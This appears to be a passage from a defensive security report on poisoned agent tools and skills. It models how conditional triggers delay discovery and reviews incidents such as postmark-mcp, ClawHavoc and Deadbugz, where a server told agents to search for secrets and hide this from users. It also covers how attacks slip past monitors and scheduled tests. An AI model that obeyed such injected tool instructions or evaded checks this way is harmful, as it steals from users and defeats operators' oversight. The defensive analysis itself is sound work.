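Chance that n independent tests all miss it = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one in 2,000 of a company's tasks involves an invoice above €20,000. The chance that 100 ordinary tests include no such invoice is 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. The tester needs about 5,990 tests (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9995) to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

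An attack that sometimes fails is even harder to find this way. If it succeeds in a fraction *a* of the tasks that meet the condition, *p* × *a* replaces *p* in the formula. The table includes the 88% and 12% from *Plant, Persist, Trigger*.

| Attack success rate when the condition is met | Tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one malicious act |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5,990 |
| 88% | 6,810 |
| 50% | 11,980 |
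| 12% | 49,930 |

The tester must also recognise the malicious act when it happens. A tester who would spot a false bank account only half the time needs about twice as many tests as one who would always spot it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in language models, which developers test on hundreds or thousands of requests before users send billions. Jones and colleagues give each request its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, so the chance of at least one failure in n requests is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They estimate these probabilities for the test requests, including those that produced no failure, and extrapolate from the ten highest. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

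This method might help with a condition written in a tool's description, since the model may have a small but measurable chance of acting on a near miss. It can't help with the invoice tool, because the code sets the probability of triggering the attack to exactly zero for every invoice at or below €20,000, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the agent's real work. *MCPShield* (2026) includes a test server that offers weather tools and switches them to malicious versions between the fifth and fifteenth call. If the call count resets whenever the server restarts, 1,000 one-call tests that each restart the server would find nothing, while a single session of 20 calls would reach the switch. A rare trigger also hides an attack only from testers who sample ordinary tasks, and a tester who suspects that the amount matters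 can try a large invoice.

### Acts before discovery

Suppose that once the tool is in use, each malicious act has the same probability, d, of leading someone to discover the attack, and that discovery ends it. The average number of acts, including the one that gives the attack away, is then 1/d. If d is 2%, the average is 50 acts, but half of such attacks end by the 35th act and about one in 20 lasts beyond the 148th.

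The formula does not include how often the attack acts. Suppose a tool handles 200 tasks a day across all its customers. An attack that acts on every task takes six hours to act 50 times, and one that acts once a day takes 50 days. The narrow attack has more time and can choose its victims, but the total number of acts is no higher.

Schechter and Smith derived the same relationship for thieves who break into computer systems, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (2003). Their "serial thief" uses one unreported software flaw against victim after victim until the defenders find and fix it. Adding up the expected profit from each theft, weighted by the chance that the flaw is still usable, gives:

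Value of the flaw to the thief = (expected loot per theft − expected punishment per theft) ÷ chance that each theft exposes the flaw

If every theft succeeds, the attacker's expected income is the value of one theft multiplied by 1/d, where d is the chance that a theft exposes the attack. Doubling d halves that income, even if defenders never stop a theft in progress.

In this model, exposure means that the defenders work out how the thief got in and repair the flaw. For a poisoned tool, d is likewise the chance that someone traces an attack to the tool and removes it. If users notice 10% of wrong payments, trace 40% of those to the invoice tool and then remove it half the time, d is only 2%. People may therefore notice an attack's effects many times before anyone removes the tool.

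### Inspection that does not wait for an act

Someone may also find a poisoned tool before it does any visible harm, for example by reading its code or auditing its supplier. Suppose this has a 1% chance of happening each day, whether or not the tool acts. If the tool acts r times a day, the daily chance of discovery is roughly r × d + 0.01, and:

Expected acts = r ÷ (r × d + 0.01)

| Acts per day | Average time to discovery | Expected acts |
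|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 hours | 50 |
| 1 | 33 days | 33 |
| 0.1 (one every ten days) | 83 days | 8 |

The last row is for a condition that one task in 2,000 meets, at 200 tasks a day. Inspection barely affects the broad attack, which is over before most inspections happen. It prevents many of the narrow attacks' acts, because every quiet day carries a 1% risk and brings the attacker little.

A narrow attack therefore has to gain more from each act. Each act must be worth at least 1.5 times as much as the broad attack's average act if the narrow attack acts once a day, and at least six times as much if it acts once every ten days. Large invoices could easily meet either requirement.

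*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) analyses a similar choice for governments that have secret ways to break into an opponent's computers. It calls the chance that such a method remains usable after being used its "Stealth", and the chance that it remains usable after a period without use its "Persistence". A poisoned tool can likewise be discovered either when it is used in an attack or while it is dormant.

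In one example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, using the resource halves its chance of surviving, and a gain a year later is worth 10% less. If Persistence, the chance that an unused resource survives the year, is 10%, the attacker should use the resource at once, whatever the stakes, but if it is 100%, the attacker should wait for stakes of at least 4. Waiting is most worthwhile when using the resource is likely to expose it, leaving it unused is safe, and the stakes are occasionally far higher than usual. When the stakes never change, as for a criminal selling stolen card details, the best policy is to start immediately and continue as long as possible.

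According to a University of Kent blog post, users of this model have to guess some probabilities and measure things that nobody can measure, such as an attack's effect. The same objection applies to the 2% and 1% used for the invoice tool, which are illustrative. The formula shows how the quantities affect each other, but can't predict how long a real attack would last.

### Where the model breaks

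| Assumption | What can break it | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Every act is equally noticeable | Large payments get a second check, or the condition selects victims who seldom check | Defender in the first case, attacker in the second |
| People judge each act separately | Victims share reports, or a monitor combines weak signs | Usually the defender |
| Discovery ends the attack at once | Removal takes time, and copies survive | Attacker, especially with a broad attack |
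| Inspection has the same chance of success every day | A repeated check has the same blind spot each time | Attacker, especially with a narrow attack |
| Acts come at a steady rate | The tool waits for a date or for more users | Attacker, if nobody inspects during the wait |

The assumption about noticeability matters most for the claim that selectivity does not gain the attacker more acts. Selectivity can gain more acts, but only when the selected acts are harder to notice. If a finance department checks large invoices so carefully that d rises to 10%, the attack that acts once a day gets only nine acts. If the condition instead selects payments that people rarely check and d falls to 0.5%, the attack gets 67, more than the broad attack's 50.

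Shared reports matter because one odd event is often not enough to reveal an attack. Suppose each company treats one wrong payment as a clerical error and investigates only after a second. An attack that hits 1,000 companies once each might never prompt an investigation. If the companies reported to a common body that investigated after any two reports, and each wrong payment had a 2% chance of being reported, the investigation would begin after 100 wrong payments on average.

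The theory of covert communication studies how much a sender can transmit over a noisy channel before a watcher who combines all the evidence can tell that anyone is transmitting. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) describes a "square root law", under which this amount grows only with the square root of the number of times the sender uses the channel.

As a rough parallel, suppose 1% of harmless calls are known to look odd, and a monitor compares the number of odd calls with that rate. In 10,000 calls, about 100 would look odd, give or take 10, so ten malicious calls could pass as ordinary variation. If traffic grows a hundredfold to a million calls, about 10,000 would look odd, give or take 100, so about 100 malicious calls could pass, which is ten times as many.

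Against such a monitor, an attacker can carry out more acts by spreading them among more harmless calls, so 1/d is the wrong formula. But the acts' share of the traffic has to keep falling as the traffic grows. The law applies to tools only by analogy, and it has exceptions even in its own field. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) lists settings in which senders can exceed its limit, for example with the help of a cooperating third party.

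Field data fit the idea that narrow attacks last longer, but do not establish it. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), Bilge and Dumitras used security records from 11 million computers to study 18 software flaws that attackers exploited before they became public. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and 15 of the flaws were each used against fewer than 1,000 of the computers. However, the article does not compare how long narrow and broad attacks lasted, and the Conficker worm, a broad attack, infected about 370,000 machines and escaped detection for more than two months.

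### What a condition costs the attacker

The most obvious drawback of a selective attack is that it reaches fewer victims. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims from those that take effort for each victim. The second kind reaches far fewer people, so the attacker has to find victims worth much more than average. That requires wealth to be visible and concentrated among a few people.

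An attacker can spend more on learning about victims than the information earns. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which might occasionally get a thief into a bank account. Learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

But a tool's trigger condition does not always need this kind of research. An attacker can apply a €20,000 threshold to every customer at no extra cost. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* argues that attackers need either costs that grow more slowly than the number of targets or an efficient way of finding good targets in a large population, and a remote tool may provide both. Customers send the tool their names, amounts and requests in normal use, so the attacker can learn from the calls who is worth attacking.

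The attacker still depends on the victim's habits. If a company starts splitting large purchases into several smaller invoices, the condition may never occur again. If a model has to interpret the condition and acts on only 12% of the tasks that meet it, the attack that would have acted once a day acts about ten times before discovery instead of 33.

Even rare misfires also hurt the attacker, since they can expose the tool without producing the intended gain. Suppose the attack acts on one large invoice a day and also misfires on 0.3% of the other 199 tasks. The misfires add about 0.6 acts a day and reduce the expected number of useful acts from 33 to 24, which removes more than a quarter of the attack's value.

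A condition can also be evidence of intent. A tool that returns wrong bank accounts at random might have a bug, but code that substitutes an account after checking for one customer's name is very hard to explain innocently. Guo and colleagues observe that whether an agent skill is malicious usually depends on whether its advertised task justifies its actions. A condition unrelated to that task is difficult to justify. Specificity therefore works against stealth when someone can read the condition, because it is stronger evidence of intent than a crude fault.

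An attacker could avoid showing the condition to everyone by sending a special version of the tool to one victim. But Bilge and Dumitras point out that security products that score files partly by how common they are will single out rare ones. So the attacker must either put the condition in a widely used file, where many people could find it, or create a rare one that could attract attention.

### When a broad, quick attack pays better

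An attacker gains little from selectivity when every victim is worth about the same, or when one act takes everything of value, as when a tool copies a password. Copying the same password again the next day adds risk but no profit, so the attacker does better by reaching more people.

Slow removal helps a broad attack more than a selective one. If the tool stays in use for 12 hours after discovery, an attack that acts 200 times a day acts another 100 times, for a total of 150. An attack that acts once a day adds half an act, for a total of about 34. To match the broad attack's total value, each act of the selective attack would have to be worth about 4.4 times the broad attack's average, up from 1.5.

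A 12-hour delay in removing malicious skills is realistic, but it may understate how long the harm can last. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign in which hosting platforms removed malicious skills within 12 hours of being told about them. Copies remained on other sites and on the computers of people who had already installed them, and the skill system doesn't send withdrawal notices to installed copies. Some skills also write instructions into files that the agent reads at the start of later sessions, so the harm can continue after the user deletes the skill.

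Schechter and Smith analyse quick attacks separately, as "parallel theft", in which the thief automates the attack and hits many victims before anyone can distribute a repair. Automation makes it harder to take the most valuable thing from each victim, and a burst of break-ins is harder to hide. In their model, each extra victim also raises the risk of losing all the loot. If every victim holds the same amount and adds two percentage points to that risk, expected profit peaks at 25 victims, when the thief has a 50% chance of ending up with nothing.

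A broad attack can last for years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole login details for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, from March 2021 to November 2024. People and automated systems downloaded it 37,100 times. If every download had been a theft, d would have been about one in 37,000. That value can't be treated as typical, because the case became known for lasting so long. But it shows that an attack can survive without a rare trigger when hardly anyone is checking.

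### What this means for defenders

Defenders can make each malicious act more likely to expose the attack, or they can inspect tools more often or more effectively. The better choice depends on how selective the attack is.

| Acts per day | Expected acts, original assumptions | With d doubled to 4% | With inspection doubled to 2% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 1 | 33 | 20 | 25 |
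| 0.1 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The two improvements are equally useful at one act every two days, where r × d equals the daily chance of detection from inspection. Raising d helps more if the attack acts more often than that, and inspection helps more if it acts less often. Since a defender does not know which attack is coming, doing some of both makes sense.

An operator can raise d by confirming payments with suppliers, keeping logs that allow an error to be traced to a tool, and reporting incidents to other customers. Schechter and Smith add that organisations known for sharing such information become less attractive targets, and that insurers could encourage sharing by paying claims only when the victim reports promptly.

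But adding a monitor or scanner does not help by itself, because its alarms may not distinguish malicious sessions from harmless ones. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports that a rule-based runtime monitor flagged every session, malicious or harmless. Cisco's MCP scanner, which inspects a server's tool list before the agent runs, flagged 15.9% of the malicious sessions and 16.3% of the harmless ones.

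Better inspection need not take much staff time. The 2025 paper *One Detector Fits All* reports results from running a detector for malicious Python packages in two settings for 37 days. The detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day among 91,949 from PyPI, with about two false alarms a day. It raised 1.24 false alarms a day when monitoring the 1,596 packages that one large company used.

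Repeating the same inspection may add nothing, however. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) examines PyGuard, another detector for Python packages, which missed 19 malicious packages in its main test. Eight of them imported a malicious package, six fetched code while running, and five kept the harmful part in files that were not written in Python. PyGuard analyses only the Python code inside a package, so it would miss all 19 however often it ran. An operator gains more from adding a second method that looks beyond that code.

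Researchers have also used game theory to study when to defend against a hidden attacker. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) analyses a game in which the attacker can observe the defender, and proves that defending at regular intervals and attacking at random times are best responses to each other. Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, have the defender act at random intervals instead. For tools, a regular schedule is fine for comparing an installed file with the approved version, but a remote server that can recognise a scheduled test can return correct answers until the test is over.

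If inspection cannot help with detection, as can happen when the code runs on a remote server, the attack that acts once every ten days lasts 500 days on average instead of 83, and acts 50 times instead of eight. The operator then depends entirely on noticing the acts, or on a contract that gives someone else the right to examine the server.

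## What known incidents show

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server in real use. The server, postmark-mcp, let an agent send email and copied every message to its developer. In 2026, researchers documented several hundred malicious agent skills and at least one server whose attack waits for a trigger condition. Most of these attacks were much less selective than the invoice tool, although that may partly reflect which attacks people can find.

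### postmark-mcp

Postmark, an email delivery service, publishes its own MCP server. An independent developer copied that server's code and published it under the same name on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. According to Koi, the developer released 15 versions that worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every outgoing email to the developer's address. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, so users had no public warning for eight days.

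Sending any email triggered the attack, and everyone who ran the altered version was a victim. Only the effect was narrow, in that the attack added a blind copy to each email. The email still reached the right person with the right text, and recipients cannot see a blind copy. The model received only confirmation that the email had been sent. Unlike the diverted emails in Invariant Labs' demonstration, these gave nobody a reason to complain. The extra address did appear in email logs, which Koi advised users to search.

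Koi says its monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behaviour when version 1.0.16 came out, and its researchers then read the code. This worked because the code was public and there were clean versions to compare it with. Koi says the tool had become part of developers' daily routine, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September. If that is right, the clean period lasted two days, and most of the trust came from Postmark's name.

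The number of victims is uncertain. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed 20% were in active use, and estimated that 300 organisations were sending between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT gives a total of about 1,643 downloads, some of which were probably automated.

In the discovery model, d is the chance that one malicious act exposes the attack. If only ten organisations had each sent ten emails a day, the tool would have copied 800 emails in eight days, far fewer than Koi estimates. Koi's account mentions no victim who noticed. If none did, and the emails count as independent trials, the 95% upper bound on d is about 0.4%, well below the 2% used in the invoice example. With Koi's lowest estimate, 24,000 emails, the bound is about one in 8,000. An attack can therefore operate constantly and stay hidden from its victims if each act changes nothing they look at.

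The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but existing installations kept copying email until their operators removed them.

### ClawHavoc and other skill campaigns

ClawHub, the registry for the personal agent OpenClaw, let anyone upload a skill. According to SC Media, the Koi researcher Oren Yomtov audited all 2,857 skills with the help of his own OpenClaw agent and judged 341 malicious. He linked 335 of these to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Secure Blink, a security news site, dates the first malicious uploads to 27 January 2026 and the audit to 1–2 February, so the oldest had been available for about six days.

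Many of the skills posed as tools for automated cryptocurrency trading. Their instructions were to install a supposed prerequisite, which was malware for macOS or Windows. Some of these instructions were addressed to the user and others to the agent. Paul McCarty of OpenSourceMalware, which reported the same campaign, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware stole wallet keys, exchange credentials, login keys and browser passwords. He also said the skills all used the same control server. That made the campaign cheap to run, but an investigator who had identified one skill could use the server's address to find the others.

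Published counts of malicious skills vary widely. *Do Not Mention This to the User* and *MalSkills* cover several registries, while the other counts below are for OpenClaw's skills.

| Count | Material | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, as Unit 42 reports it | Skills from OpenClaw's first weeks | Not given | About 17% |
| Koi | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the time | 341 | 11.9% |
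| *Exploring the Emerging Threats* | 3,984 skills | 76 | 1.9% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 skills in seven registries | 400 | 0.27% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 skills in two registries | 157 | 0.16% |

Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company whose products now include Koi's. The count of 76 malicious skills comes from *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026). The researchers confirmed each case by hand but did not have time to review everything their detectors had flagged. Guo and colleagues attribute the same count to the security company Snyk and give the total of 3,984. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* reports at least 1,184 malicious skills in ClawHub's history, including skills the registry had already removed.

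Some of the larger headline figures include accidental flaws as well as attacks. Snyk reported that 36.82% of the skills it audited had at least one security flaw and 13.4% had a critical one. Flaws include honest mistakes, such as a password left in the code, so neither percentage measures the share of skills that are malicious.

One publisher can also account for much of a count. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a single actor used one template to produce 85 of the 157 malicious skills, each impersonating a different brand and containing the same 26 lines. Guo and colleagues found that 86.3% of their 703 real examples used a fake prerequisite and 247 targeted cryptocurrency. Only 12 tried to take over the agent, for example by changing its goals or identity.

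ClawHub began screening skills after the first reports, but Unit 42 found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked between February and May 2026. Two used the ClawHavoc method with a new control server and different malware, so removing the original skills had evidently not ended the campaign. Another had passed both of the registry's automatic checks, and people could still download it in mid-May, although the company JFrog had disclosed it in March.

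The other two had unusual aims. A financial-advice skill called money-radar, for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, made the agent recommend products through the publisher's referral links. It loaded those links from the publisher's website each time it ran, so the publisher could change them after installation. The other skill, letssendit, had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token cheaply before its public launch and sell it once the agents had helped create demand.

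The referral scheme may have been the hardest of the five to notice during use. A user would get a plausible recommendation and a working link, with no missing money or stolen password to investigate. But the instruction to use the publisher's links was in the skill's main file, so anyone who read Chinese could have found it by opening that file.

### Deadbugz, a server with a trigger condition

The clearest real example of a trigger condition is a server that offered text formatting and summarising, which Fogel (2026) describes in *Deadbugz*, a report for the company Pillar Security. The server counted each client's tool calls and provided ordinary descriptions for the first three. After that, it returned instructions for the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, and to hide the search from the user.

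On 10 August 2026, one GitHub account proposed adding the server, or a hidden local script, to 23 unrelated software projects within about 75 minutes. Seventeen of these proposals would have connected a project to the remote server. When Fogel reviewed all 23 proposals, 19 were closed, four were still open, and no project had accepted one through GitHub's normal process. Pillar published its report on 12 August. Fogel names no victims and does not report that the server obtained any secrets.

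A tester who made only one or two calls would have seen a clean tool, but an ordinary user could meet the condition within minutes by reaching the fourth call. The server did not target particular people or valuable tasks, and it looked for a broad range of secrets. Its condition is much more like the delay in *MCPShield*'s test server than a €20,000 invoice threshold.

The evidence in this case was unusually complete. The operator had published the server's source code, and Fogel confirmed with harmless requests that the live server behaved as the code indicated. One account had also made a burst of similar proposals, which linked the parts of the operation. A private remote server offered quietly to one company would have left neither public source code nor a pattern of proposals.

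### What OX Security's figures describe

*Plug and Pray*, a study by OX Security, which sells software security products, covered 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they came from npm, the Python registry PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. The total therefore includes many packages unrelated to agents, and none of the percentages for MCP servers is a share of that total.

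| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 22% | Flagged MCP servers with tool poisoning or prompt injection |
| 16% | Flagged MCP servers with code that runs on installation or import |
| 26% and 0% | The same two categories for agent skills |
| 67% | Servers on infrastructure the publisher controls; the article does not say whether this means all servers or only flagged ones |
| 82% | Servers malicious in the first version OX observed; presumably a share of malicious servers, since the alternative is that most servers are malicious |

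The 22% is a share of the flagged servers, not the share of all MCP servers that are poisoned. The article does not give the number of flagged servers or the number OX confirmed as malicious. At least 62% of the flagged servers had neither problem, even if no server had both, so OX must have flagged them for something else.

The 82% suggests that an operator who waits for a tool to change would miss most malicious servers, because they have no clean version to compare against. But the first version OX observed may not have been the first one published. A server poisoned in May would count as malicious from the start in a study that began in July. Deadbugz is also hard to classify, because its code contained the attack from the beginning but an agent received clean descriptions at first.

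If 67% applies to servers in general, outsiders cannot check the running code of most of them. That alone does not make those servers suspicious, because it is normal for suppliers to run services on their own machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes a separate OX report on 15,465 servers from three public registries. That report examines where servers are located and who could take over abandoned addresses, so its percentages should not be combined with those from *Plug and Pray*.

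### Are real attackers selective?

The table classifies the main cases by when they act, whom they affect and what they do.

| Case | When | Whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Every email | Everyone with the altered version | Copies the email to one address |
| ClawHavoc | When the fake prerequisite runs | Anyone who installs it, often cryptocurrency traders | Steals many kinds of credentials |
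| money-radar | Every financial question | Users in three markets | Inserts referral links |
| letssendit | When the agent joins the scheme | Anyone who installs it | Moves cryptocurrency to the operator |
| Deadbugz | After three tool calls | Any connected agent | Seeks many kinds of credentials |

None of these attacks was designed to wait for a rare event in the victim's work or to target a particular company or person. Attackers mostly narrowed their pool of victims through the tool's advertised purpose, which takes no extra effort. A trading assistant, for example, will attract people with cryptocurrency without the attacker having to identify them.

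Two of the five incidents have a narrow effect, and in both the user's task appears complete. The credential thieves had less reason to be careful because, under the discovery model, a broad, quick attack is the better choice when one act takes everything of value.

More selective attacks exist. *Do Not Mention This to the User* mentions two skills that stay dormant until they receive a particular codeword. It also reports that conditional triggers made up 18.4% of the undocumented features in the malicious skills it examined. One skill can have several such features, so the share of skills that were selective may differ. Some of the trigger conditions may also occur as often as Deadbugz's third call.

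Many laboratory attacks are also unconditional, including most of those described earlier. But none of the documented incidents involved a tool as selective as the one in *Les Dissonances* that altered only searches for one political candidate. On this evidence, the known attacks were less selective than the most selective laboratory ones, and attackers usually did not need to be more selective to reach their victims.

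### Why known cases are a biased sample

Researchers found each case above by examining public code, public text or a tool's behaviour in a test. These cases therefore provide some evidence about inspection, but very little about how often victims trace a wrong result to a tool. The invoice tool would be missing from all of these collections unless a supplier complained and someone traced the error back to the server.

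The bias can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Suppose researchers are k times as likely to catch an ordinary malicious skill as one that waits for a codeword. Then:

True ratio of codeword skills to ordinary ones = k × ratio among known cases

The known ratio in *Do Not Mention This to the User* is 2 to 155.

| How much easier ordinary skills are to catch (k) | Estimated share of malicious skills that wait for a codeword |
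|---|---|
| Equally easy (1) | 1.3% |
| 10 times | 11% |
| 100 times | 56% |

Nobody has measured k, so the two skills are consistent with codewords being either rare or the normal method. Even if k were known, two cases would be a weak basis for an estimate.

A short test can miss attacks that need several sessions. The researchers ran each suspicious skill for at most 60 seconds. They then reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed as malicious and classed eight (1.9%) as attacks of this kind. At that rate, the 4,130 would include about 80 malicious skills in addition to the 157 confirmed.

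The researchers also found that 93.2% of the 413 contained dormant triggers that had not activated during the test. Counting all of those as attacks would bring the total to around 4,000, which is probably far too high, because legitimate software also contains code that runs only under certain settings, and the researchers do not report confirming that these skills are malicious. They call the 157 a lower bound, and the evidence does not support a more specific estimate.

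Searches also tend to find more of what researchers already recognise. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) examined 82 confirmed skills that hid a harmful function behind an innocent description, 34 of which were malicious installers. Installers may really be that common, but they also resemble malware that security companies have studied for decades. A tool that returns one wrong account number does not resemble that malware, so searches may be more likely to miss it.

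### What evidence would help

The most direct improvement would be to run current detectors on every archived version of a tool, then compare the date of the first malicious version with the date anyone reported it. That would reveal attacks that ended unnoticed and show how long each one lasted. Bilge and Dumitras used stored security records in a similar way.

*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* scanned a historical copy of ClawHub, but processed each skill only once, even if it had several versions. An attacker who poisoned one update and removed the malicious content in the next could have escaped detection. Scanning every version would fix this for packages, but not for remote servers, because outsiders never had the servers' old code.

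Random samples would help estimate how many attacks detectors miss. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, 94,093 skills matched no suspicious pattern and received no further testing. If experts examined 1,000 of these at random and found no attacks, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.3%, or roughly 280 malicious skills in the whole group. That is more than the 157 the study confirmed. Lowering the bound to 157 would require examining about 1,800 skills and finding no attacks, and the experts would have to recognise selective attacks.

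Two independent searches of the same registry can also indicate how much both have missed. If one team finds 100 malicious skills, another finds 80, and 40 are on both lists, the estimated total is 100 × 80 ÷ 40, or 200. The estimate is too low if both teams miss the same well-hidden attacks, so they should use methods with different blind spots. A new method can find many new cases. *MalSkills* reports 400 confirmed malicious skills, of which 262 were previously undisclosed cases in three registries that already had security checks.

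For remote servers, the best evidence may be in private records. Operators who keep complete tool descriptions and outputs could search them after an incident and share what they find. An attacker's records could be even more informative. Deadbugz's code had an optional function that reported each connection, each client's first call and each activation to its operator. If the operator used it, investigators who obtained the records could count how many clients connected and how many reached the trigger.

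## Detecting a tool that misbehaves only under some conditions

Operators who can't read a remote tool's code need several checks that fail for different reasons, because a few trial calls reveal little about a selective attack. The table lists the checks in the order an operator would set them up.

| Step | Reason | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record who controls the tool | Shows whom the operator is trusting | Research on each tool, repeated when control changes | A trusted supplier can be dishonest or compromised |
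| 2. Fix the version and compare later definitions | Reveals changes after approval | Someone has to review each change | The first version may be poisoned, and remote code is hidden |
| 3. Run matched tasks with and without the tool | Separates the tool's effects from the agent's ordinary mistakes | Needs a trusted source of correct results | The tasks may not meet the trigger condition |
| 4. Vary users, dates, amounts and data | Gives more trigger conditions a chance to occur | The number of combinations grows quickly | No test covers every combination |
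| 5. Plant canaries | Reveals theft with few false alarms | Someone has to place and monitor them | The attack may steal nothing, or ignore the bait |
| 6. Check every call when the agent makes it | Can stop a harmful call whatever triggered it | Delay and false alarms | A harmful call can look ordinary |
| 7. Limit what the tool and agent can reach | Reduces the damage from an attack nobody notices | Blocks some legitimate work | The harm may fall within the limits |
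| 8. Keep searchable logs | Finds earlier harm once someone discovers the attack | Storage, and the risk of holding private data | The logs may omit the evidence or expire too soon |

### Who controls the tool

The record should list the publisher, the accounts that can release updates, the host of any remote server, and the other packages the tool loads. In the postmark-mcp case, asking Postmark whether it had published the package could have exposed the impersonation before anyone installed it.

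A digital signature helps with this step, but it proves only who released a file. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) explains that the signature covers a hidden routine along with the code around it. It also covers a release in which the publisher has unknowingly moved to a compromised version of another package.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers listed in the public MCP registry and found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of security weaknesses in its code. The scan mostly found careless settings rather than deliberate attacks, so it doesn't show whether popular servers are less often malicious.

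Control of a server can also change while its name stays the same. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. An operator who has recorded the host can at least notice the move and ask the supplier about it.

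### What version comparison can show

To compare versions, the operator stores a copy or a hash of everything it approved. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. The client then checks the tool against the stored copy or hash and asks for approval again if anything differs. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, recommends both measures because the protocol has no built-in way to verify that a tool is unchanged since approval.

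The operator has to keep its own copy of the tool definitions because the public registry doesn't store them. Kraishan found none in the registry's 72,606 version records. In those records, about half of the servers with several versions had changed their description, packages or remote address, and half of those had first done so within a day. Most of these changes are probably harmless, so reviewers may start approving them without reading them, as people do with frequent approval requests.

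Reviews could start with servers where a description was rewritten or a destination moved while the identifier stayed the same. These servers had about three times the odds of a serious security weakness. Kraishan suggests that the changes and the weaknesses may both result from careless maintenance, so such a change is a reason to look more closely but not evidence of an attack.

Operators should pin the versions of a tool's dependencies as well as the version of the tool itself. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the same calls to 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses although their version numbers stayed the same. Three were weather tools with new content, and one was a documentation tool that gradually began recommending different pages. The other three changed their error messages after a reinstallation, because they accepted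 a range of versions of a dependency and received a newer one. The researchers found no evidence of malice, but a poisoned package could arrive by the same route.

Comparison with the first version can't help if that version was already poisoned, as OX Security's figures suggest is usual for malicious servers. A match then confirms only that the operator still has the poisoned version.

The supplier of a remote server holds both a tool's definition and its code but sends the client only the definition. The operator can read any changes to the definition but can't see whether the code changed too. If the supplier changes only the code, the definition still matches the approved copy.

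Deadbugz sent ordinary descriptions until a client had made three calls, so a comparison at installation would have found nothing wrong. The client should compare definitions every time it receives them, under each account that uses the tool.

### Comparing behaviour

An operator who can't see a tool's code can compare its current behavior with its behavior at approval. Chen and colleagues automated this with a program that generates up to 512 valid inputs for each tool at approval and stores the tool's responses. Later, the program sends a secret selection of the same inputs and compares the new responses with the stored ones, ignoring details that normally change, such as timestamps.

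The method was tested on ten tools with altered versions. For eight of them, at least some of the stored inputs revealed the change. When the program required exact matches, it accepted altered versions of these tools 15.4% of the time with eight calls, 0.6% with 32 and never with 64. It always accepted the altered versions of the other two tools, because none of the stored inputs triggered the altered behaviour.

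The researchers also gave an agent 16 tasks that used tools of this kind. The altered tools supplied wrong values in 15 of the tasks without the check and in nine with it. The benchmark scored every task as a success in both cases, so an operator who looked only at task completion would have seen no difference.

Changes that affect only some inputs are harder to catch. When a change affected one input in twenty, the program's standard comparison missed it on 14 of 22 local tools, even when it used all the stored inputs. A more sensitive comparison did better, but the researchers added it after seeing these results, so it needs testing on new tools.

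A full check can take up to 512 calls, which may take minutes in total on a slow remote server, and each legitimate update requires a new set of reference responses. The calls also need to be harmless, so the operator has to confine them to tools that only read data or to a test system. The method can't detect a server that copies data but returns the usual response. If the operator records the reference responses from a poisoned tool, the program will accept the poisoned behaviour as correct. Taking the reference responses from an independent source, such as the company's own records, avoids this problem.

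### Varying the conditions

Testers should choose unusual values deliberately, because a random sample of ordinary tasks may need thousands of tests to include a rare value. Even then, there are soon too many combinations to test. Five customer accounts, four amounts, four currencies, three dates and three positions in a session make 720 combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values, but they may miss an attack that requires three particular values at once.

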